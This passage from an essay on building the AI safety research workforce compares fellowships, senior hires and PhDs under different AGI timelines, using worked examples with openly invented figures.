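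Hiring an experienced researcher from another safety organization mostly moves the shortage to that organization, so the field gains only the difference between the value of their new work and their old work. People from outside the field add much more, if they can learn quickly enough which problems matter. In 2026, MATS announced the Residency for them. It lasts 6 to 24 months, takes up to 30 people a year and requires applicants to have a substantial body of work, though not necessarily in AI safety. One track is for professors, policy researchers and senior industry researchers who need time to redirect their work. Another offers a two-year staff research post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc.

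Junior researchers cost less than senior ones, and there are far more of them. Some will turn out to be exceptional, and they have more working years ahead of them if the deadline is distant. The field has to train them if it will still need senior people in the 2030s. With a two-year deadline, though, even a good junior researcher would have little time to contribute.

Funding junior researchers has gone wrong if their supervisors are publishing less than before, or if former fellows keep moving to other fellowships instead of jobs. If most senior hires came from other safety organizations, the money has added few people to the field. After several months, a senior hire from outside the field may still need colleagues to tell them which questions matter, in which case the organization is paying a senior salary for junior work. Some hiring managers already worry about this, sometimes too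 much. A former public health official said several people had told her that government employees were too rule-bound for AI safety work, although her job had mostly been to act quickly with poor information.

### Short trials or long observation

Employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted more than three months to watch people work. But some also suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though it would mean giving up most of the research.

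Hiring people after a long period of observation has the better record so far. More than 80% of the first group of Anthropic's fellows produced papers, and more than 40% later joined the company full-time, according to an unofficial copy of the page *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. Anthropic could watch the fellows work for months before making offers. But it also selected them carefully, so the selection may explain the result as much as the observation does.

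The argument for short trials is that written applications predict little about who will do well, so it is better to watch 500 people for a month than 120 people for a season. One organization found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But people with jobs and families can't easily leave for four weeks, so short trials favor students and the unemployed over the experienced people employers say they want.

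A program could combine the two by taking in many people for four weeks and keeping the best third for a year. MATS already has two stages, but it accepts about 80% of those who apply for the extension. That rate makes sense if nearly all fellows are good, but it is too high if employers still find that a fifth or more of extension fellows need close supervision.

Short trials fail because they reward speed. Someone who gets a neat result in four weeks with a lot of help from AI agents may have no idea what to do next. To find out whether people who did well in trials often struggled six months later, an employer would have to keep the trial scores and compare them with later performance, which few organizations seem to do. A long observation period fails when the best people accept other offers before it ends.

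### Researchers or managers

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the 2024 edition of the MATS interviews, found that hiring needs depend on the size of the organization. Teams of fewer than ten people wanted researchers who could run experiments. Those with 10 to 30 people put managers and good communicators first, alongside researchers. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called training these managers and communicators, whom he calls "Amplifiers", the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

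The usual argument for training research managers is that a good manager lets several researchers get more done. A research manager doesn't have to be an excellent researcher, so some people training for research might achieve more as managers. An organization that can't find a head of operations may be unable to hire its next five researchers. Few fellowships train people for these jobs, and MATS didn't add a track for founders and field-builders until Autumn 2026.

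AI could weaken this argument. If agents replace most junior researchers, there will be fewer people to manage, and directing agents depends much more on understanding the research than managing people does. A manager is a good choice for an organization that is about to grow, but a poor one for a team of six that plans to stay that size and run more agents. If researchers on such a team spend more time in meetings after the manager arrives, the team has hired the wrong person.

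The field also disagrees about which researchers to train. Someone who hires for another safety organization complained that the quality of MATS fellows had dropped for several cohorts, and that by the end of a program half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS replied that this didn't match its experience, that technical ability had risen, and that most mentors now want people who are good at running machine-learning experiments. Both could be right. MATS trains people for the jobs that exist, but employers expect AI to take over most of those jobs. MATS acknowledged this when it guessed that mentors might come to value strategic knowledge again.

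One mentor pointed out that fellows have a reason to avoid slower, deeper work even when their mentor wants it, because their careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily recognize as achievements. He has started choosing fellows who would be happy to think for three months without much to show for it. A fellowship that cares about research taste could also ask fellows which projects they dropped and why, and give the answers some weight when deciding on extensions.

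### More places or more compute per place

A technical place at MATS in Winter 2027 costs up to about $67,000 in stipend and computing, enough to fund two places at the Autumn 2026 cost of about $30,000 each. The Autumn places cost less partly because the program was two weeks shorter.

Funding more fellowship places makes sense if money is what limits their number. In the past, the limit wasn't obviously a shortage of mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows, and it planned to take 80. But MATS chooses mentors for the quality of their research, so extra places would go to mentors it currently turns down. And a program that can't fill its existing places gains nothing from funding more.

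More compute makes sense if fellows will spend their careers directing agents, because they can't learn to do that without agents. But they can only make good use of as much agent work as they can follow. Chen and colleagues paid $4 an hour in model fees. At that rate, $16,000 a month buys 4,000 agent hours, over 20 for every hour the fellow works. In practice the ratio will be lower, because much of the budget goes on chips. Even at five agent hours per fellow hour, a beginner spends most of the time reading summaries.

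Fellows with too little compute choose questions because they need little compute to test, or wait days for results. Too much compute is harder to notice because the fellow's output looks excellent. A mentor can check for it by asking fellows to predict an experiment's result before the agents run it, and to explain any wrong predictions afterwards. If their predictions don't improve over 12 weeks, the fellowship has paid for papers but hasn't trained a researcher.

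### A funder with $1 million

Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on either fellowship places or senior hires. The numbers in this example are invented, except the MATS stipends and compute rates.

A technical fellowship at Winter 2027 rates, followed by a six-month extension with $8,000 a month for computing, costs about $161,000. Housing, travel, offices and staff might bring that to $200,000, so $1 million would pay for five fellows. Senior researchers might cost $333,000 a year each, including computing, so the same amount would fund two of them for 18 months.

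One unit is the work a senior researcher does in a year. The fellows start in six months, train for nine, and do 0.2 units a year during training, after subtracting their mentors' time. Four of the five then stay in the field and work at half a senior's pace, and half of that work would have happened without the funder. The senior hires also start in six months. They come from outside AI safety, so all their work during the grant is additional. Afterwards other employers pay them, 80% of their work continues, and half of that would have happened anyway.

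| Use of $1 million | Deadline in 2 years | Deadline in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five fellows who stay at half a senior's pace | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Five fellows who reach a senior's pace five years after training | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Two senior hires from outside the field | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Two senior hires from other safety organizations, where they did 80% as much | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a near deadline, outside senior hires do twice as well as fellows. The difference grows if people can still affect the outcome after the deadline. With three more years and a residual value of 0.5 for the seniors and 0.1 for the fellows, the totals become 4.2 and 1.8. With a distant deadline, fellows do much better than senior hires if they become senior researchers, and about as well if they never do. If they do become senior, the two options break even at a deadline of a little under seven years.

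Hiring someone senior from another safety organization is the worst choice in the table under either deadline. It is also the easiest, because employers rely on references from people they know, who mostly recommend others already in the field.

A funder who gives each deadline a 50% chance would expect 6.2 units from the outside hires. The fellows would add 5.5 units if they stay at half a senior's pace and 7.4 if they reach a senior's pace. The better choice therefore depends on how well beginners develop, which nobody has measured. The share of the fellows' work that would have happened anyway is just as uncertain. If it is three quarters instead of a half, fellows who stay at half a senior's pace would add only about 5 units even with ten years to go.

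A grant may also pay for less additional training than the funder expects. When MATS was raising money for 2026, Kidd wrote that it was already well funded by Coefficient Giving but wanted to add a third cohort and a residency. It has since added both. If a larger funder would have supported a program anyway, a million-dollar grant to it mostly saves that funder money. It is worth asking a program which places it would cut without the grant.

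Each option gives some warning of failure within the first year. If the senior hires haven't started after six months, the search is using up the advantage they were chosen for. At eight months, a funder with a two-year deadline should fill any open post with the best person available or move the money elsewhere. For the fellowships, the funder should check whether, a year after finishing, any of the five fellows is running a project they chose themselves. If none is, the funder should expect the figures in the first row of the table, and fund the next group only if it believes the deadline is far away and the next five will do better.

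## PhDs and other long training

A fellowship with its extension takes about a year, but a PhD takes three to seven, depending on the country. Three or four years is normal in Britain and much of Europe, where students usually already have a master's degree. American programs usually take five or six. Applying adds most of another year. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, explains that many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following September. A student who applies in December 2026 to a five-year program will finish in autumn 2032.

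### What a PhD teaches a future research lead

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), by Adam Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, presents a PhD as training to become a research lead, someone who comes up with research ideas, picks the best ones and decides how to respond to the results. Gleave, who co-founded the safety nonprofit FAR AI, thinks these skills usually take about five years to learn, and that people learn them only by trying many ideas and seeing which ones work.

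Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell right away whether it is promising. A student who proposes one idea a week gets about 25 judgments, with the reasoning behind them, in the time it would take to test one idea. Gleave advises students to practice predicting what several good researchers, including postdocs and older students, will think of an idea. Students who start to disagree with their supervisor's judgment are on the way to becoming leads.

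He considers the alternatives worse for this purpose. People who work independently rarely have a mentor, and he thinks most need at least an hour of mentoring every two weeks. People who join a company or nonprofit learn engineering faster, but they mostly carry out other people's ideas. He doesn't recommend a PhD for most jobs in AI safety. He admits that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety unless the people around them care about that, so they have to learn it at safety conferences and internships.

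### The argument over timelines

Alex Lawsen argued in 2023 that the choice to do a PhD should depend much more on fit than on timelines, but he allowed for exceptions. He argued that being more uncertain about when AGI will arrive means giving more weight to very near dates as well as distant ones, and that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up existing methods, which is harder to study at a university than in a company. He also thought it was a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether you could get the job you want without one.

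Tristan Cook, who had short timelines and wanted fewer people to start PhDs, worried that Lawsen's post would encourage more people to start them. Lawsen answered that they mainly disagreed about whether to decide how many people should do PhDs before considering individual cases.

Lawsen's conclusion depends on timelines mattering less than fit. The break-even calculation supports that for someone whose median timeline is seven or twelve years, but not for someone whose median is two. Some well-known forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best researchers in about two years. Cook's argument is about averages, so it gives an individual student a reason to demand a better PhD, but not necessarily a reason to turn down a PhD.

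Gleave accepted in 2024 that a PhD looks unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away. With ten years, he said, a new lead would still have about five to contribute. A commenter objected that people often confuse "in ten years" with "within ten years", which includes next year. On the simple curve used earlier to compare training routes, a median of ten years means a 29% chance that the deadline passes during a five-year PhD. The commenter is right about that risk, but the deadline could also come much later than the median, so the student would have on average about ten years to work after graduating, twice Gleave's figure.

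Gleave's argument depends most on whether a PhD teaches judgment. One reader, who has a PhD in a related field, estimated that developing and evaluating research programs takes less than 1% of a student's time. Another said that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that without a supervisor who does clear, honest work, almost any other job would be better preparation. Gleave replied that even an unremarkable supervisor's students learn to compare results with a baseline, repeat their runs and report confidence intervals, and that AI safety research by people without close training often lacks these practices. He conceded that selective admissions might explain why so many PhD students turn out well. Nobody in the discussion had data that could separate the effect of training from that of selection.

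*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a more recent post by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, argues that feedback comes too slowly, because students often find out whether a project succeeded only long after finishing it. Students may get one meeting a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert on their topic. They have little computing power and no access to the most advanced unpublished models. They also don't hear which problems companies urgently need to solve, so they can spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. *How to PhD* adds that students can lose touch with the people and current thinking in the field they hope to help.

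Gleave and this writer disagree mainly about the typical supervisor. Gleave thinks weekly meetings give a student dozens of expert judgments a year, while the other writer thinks they are too little help. Each is describing a few universities they know. They agree that the freedom to try and reject ideas builds research taste, and that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution.

The critic argues that a student who takes a PhD place can add a person to the field, while someone who wins a competitive job at a safety organization may not. The organization would otherwise hire another applicant who cares about safety, but the PhD place might go to someone with no interest in it.

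The late-2024 post agrees with Lawsen that students can leave a PhD. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work, plus about $80 per university, and the student can wait until the following September to decide, preferably after telling the supervisor. Leaving later could upset the supervisor and harm the safety community, perhaps by making professors wary of similar students.

Even so, the person who quit knows students who should leave but don't, partly because leaving feels like failure. Before starting the PhD, this writer had decided to reassess it later, and when the time came was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work would help anyone. Having planned to reassess made it easier to leave. Lock-in is therefore a strong objection for students who will never seriously reconsider, but a weak one for those who set a date to do it.

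### What people said about PhDs in 2026

An essay on career planning, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, argues that people shouldn't assume their field will look much the same when their training ends. It gives a 10% chance that AI could fully automate AI research within a year and considers this likely in about four. Most of a career's impact might then come in a few short, unpredictable periods, like the first months of COVID-19 for people who worked on pandemics. The essay concludes that spending six years on a PhD before doing anything useful would make no sense. It also cites people its writer has seen become leading experts on a narrow policy question within 12 months.

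That last observation probably applies less to research leads. Many policy questions are so new that someone can read nearly everything written about one in a few months, whereas developing research taste seems to require watching many projects succeed or fail. The pandemic comparison also partly supports long training, since some of the people who mattered in March 2020 had spent years preparing. The essay's case against PhDs depends mostly on the assumption that the student does nothing useful for six years, which is often false.

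Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, has a similar objection. According to Financial Express' *‘Law and Med school are no longer safe’*, he told Business Insider that even problems such as applying AI to robotics will be solved by the time someone finishes a PhD. This is a good reason not to commit to one topic for five years, but most PhDs consist of several shorter projects.

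Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in the slides for his talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* that a project should take less time than AI needs to make it easy, because otherwise it is better to wait and do it faster with a newer model. He also describes a graduate student who expected AGI in three years but planned to finish a PhD in two, do a postdoc and then apply for university jobs. DeepTech深科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026) reports that when he gave the talk at Stanford in June 2026, he never directly said whether young people should do PhDs. He did say that people should apply their beliefs about AI to their own plans, and his slides advise anyone who stays in academia to do something possible only there.

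Someone at the Stanford talk asked whether research taste requires long, slow exploration. Sohl-Dickstein said free exploration is valuable but AI tools might make it more efficient. If he is right, a student could develop research taste in less than five years, which would help short programs more than long ones.

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola, who supervises PhD students at MIT, disagrees about speed. He expects people to need almost as many hours as before to become experts, even with better tools. He thinks people will want human experts to understand AI's work, perhaps most of all once it is smarter than they are. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) makes the same point as *The Industrialization of Research* about losing the people who can correct AI.

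These arguments, like the earlier worry about who will become senior if nobody hires juniors, give a government or funder a reason to support some PhDs, but they don't mean any particular student should do one. Isola also has a stake in the question, because he was reassuring his own students.

His best argument for the individual is that a PhD student can change direction. Someone who starts work on one safety method in 2027 can drop it in 2029 if AI has taken it over. This answers most of Tarifi's objection if the student is free to switch, but a student hired to work on a specific grant may not be.

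### A student who could start in 2027

Suppose a student is offered a five-year PhD, from autumn 2027 to autumn 2032. On the simple curve, the chance that the deadline passes before graduation is 88% if the median deadline is late 2028, 45% if it is late 2033, and 29% if it is late 2038, which matches Ord's median for transformative AI.

The figures below are invented, except for those forecasts. One unit is a year's work by an experienced researcher who is not a lead. In a research job starting in autumn 2027, the student would do half a unit a year for two years and then one unit a year. If they do a PhD and the supervisor's projects are useful to AI safety now, they would do 0.3 units a year for the first two years and 0.7 for the last three. If the topic has nothing to do with safety, they would do none during the PhD. After either PhD, they would be a lead and do 1.5 units a year. Work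 counts until the deadline or 2057, whichever comes first.

| Choice | Median late 2028 | Median late 2033 | Median late 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research job instead of the PhD | 1.5 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Finish, on a topic unrelated to safety | 0.5 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| Finish, with a supervisor whose projects are useful now | 1.3 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| The same, deferred for a year of half-speed research | 1.2 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
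| The same, but leave after two years for a full-speed research job | 1.3 | 7.5 | 12.2 |

Choosing a supervisor with useful projects improves the result of a PhD under every forecast, and more than doubles it under the near one. To beat the job under the near forecast, a PhD with such a supervisor must make the student at least 2.1 times as productive as the job would. The threshold is 1.2 under the middle forecast and 1.1 under the distant one. With an unrelated topic, the three thresholds rise to 4.2, 1.5 and 1.3.

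If the field grows 20% a year, which makes early work more valuable, the PhD with useful projects has to make the student 4.0, 1.7 or 1.6 times as productive to match the job, depending on the forecast. At the assumed 1.5, the job is narrowly better even under the distant forecast. A student who expects many new people to enter the field therefore has more reason to turn down the PhD.

If the student would need two years to find the job, the job's values drop to 0.8, 6.4 and 10.9, and the PhD with useful projects is better under all three forecasts. A student with the near forecast should probably take the job if they have a firm offer, and otherwise start the PhD and keep applying.

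Work after the deadline could also put the PhD ahead under the near forecast. Suppose people can affect the outcome for five years after the deadline, and PhD graduates keep half their productivity by directing and checking AI, while people who took the job contribute nothing. Finishing the PhD is then worth about 2.6 units instead of 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the job. Assuming that people who took the job contribute nothing favors the PhD, since someone who spends several years in a good research team may also learn to judge AI's work.

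Deferring an already useful PhD for a year reduces its value by about 4% to 6%, so deferring is worthwhile only if the student learns something during the year or it changes their decision. A fellowship might do both. If the current offer is on an unrelated topic, spending a year to get a better supervisor is worth it under every forecast in this example, but the student would probably have to apply again, with no guarantee of another offer.

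Under the near forecast, committing in advance to leave after two years is no better than finishing, and under the others it is clearly worse. Leaving early is much more useful as an option for a student whose forecast shortens or who gets a good offer. Financial Express reports that the chair of Chicago's computer science department described a student with no professional experience who dropped out for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance. But a high salary from an AI company is not evidence that the work will help with alignment.

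*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* proposes a different exercise. Readers write down the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the best plan for each year. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk, multiply that by the probability of its year and follow the plan with the highest result. This is a good way to check whether you have a plan for each date. However, it counts each plan's effect only in the year the plan was made for, and a plan made for 2032 would also have some effect if AGI arrived in 2042. It is better to add up each plan's effects under every forecast. With equal weights, the PhD with useful projects comes to 9.0 units and the job to 7.3. With 70% on the near forecast and 15% on each of the others, the gap narrows and the totals are 4.8 and 4.1.

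### Checking a supervisor before accepting

Gleave tells applicants to ask how good the supervisor is at research and mentoring, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much freedom students have to choose projects. Current and former students are the best people to ask about mentoring. The critic adds that applicants should find out whether the professor has already chosen a project for them. A grant for an unrelated subject would rule a professor out, but one with money for a useful project might suit someone who expects a near deadline, because the work can start immediately.

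The topic has to be something a university can do. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but then need someone with a bigger budget to try it on a large one. Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and attacks designed to expose a model's weaknesses need less computing power. AI agents already do some of this work well when they have a score to improve. *PhD Resources*, a 2026 guide for prospective students, warns that small changes to models and small gains on benchmarks are no longer enough for a PhD. A student would do better to work on deciding what a benchmark should measure, which AI has not yet taken over.

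### A yearly review

The review works best if the student chooses the date before starting and compares the PhD with jobs they could actually get. The table uses the same invented figures, with no field growth, and assumes that the student could leave for a job at one unit a year. Staying is better if the student's median deadline, counted from the day of the review, is further away than this:

| Years of the PhD left | Projects useful now | Unrelated topic |
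|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |

If the field grows 20% a year, the first figure rises from 2.1 years to 4.8. The bar drops quickly as graduation approaches, so a student who is unsure should think hardest in the first two or three years.

Other things should also make the student reconsider:

- A new model reproduces their last project in a few days. This is usually a reason to change topic. If it happens twice, and the supervisor won't allow a change, it is a reason to leave.
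- AI agents show some of the signs that the deadline is close, such as writing acceptable papers on unpublished alignment questions.
- The student's predictions about which ideas will work are no better than a year ago. They are then not getting the research taste that was the main reason to be there.
- The supervisor rarely comments on new ideas, and nobody else in the department does either.
- No safety researcher outside the university has used the student's work or wants to.
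- The student has an offer from a team with a better mentor and more useful projects.
- The student has been unhappy and unproductive for most of the year.

A review can also lead a student to stay longer. If AI companies agree to slow down for a year or two, a student who was about to leave may have time to finish.

### Mistakes to avoid

*How to do a PhD in AI safety* points out that research is a PhD student's main activity, and that this includes making sure people know about the results. Lawsen gave the example of Collin Burns, who published an influential paper in the second year of his PhD. Some students treat a PhD as five years of preparation in which no useful research happens, and they are likely to choose worse topics and wait too long to show their work to anyone.

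Someone writing a thesis on a subject unrelated to alignment may learn good research habits, but their work before graduation does nothing for the field. To justify the PhD, they need longer AI timelines, or a much larger gain from the training, than someone who studies safety throughout.

Many people do a PhD because it is the obvious next step or because they enjoyed their master's thesis. Enjoying a thesis is only weak evidence that they will enjoy a longer project under a different supervisor, and they can test this more quickly by doing an internship or fellowship first. Others reject a PhD just because of one famous forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon. Ord warns against picking whichever credible date suits you, and people can do that with early or late dates.

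AI tools make it easy to produce papers without learning much. Sohl-Dickstein, who no longer writes his own code, still advises young researchers to write the first draft of a paper themselves, because they work out what they think by writing it. AI can then look for holes in the argument. A student who skips writing first drafts to publish more may finish in 2032 with an impressive list of papers but little ability to judge other people's papers.
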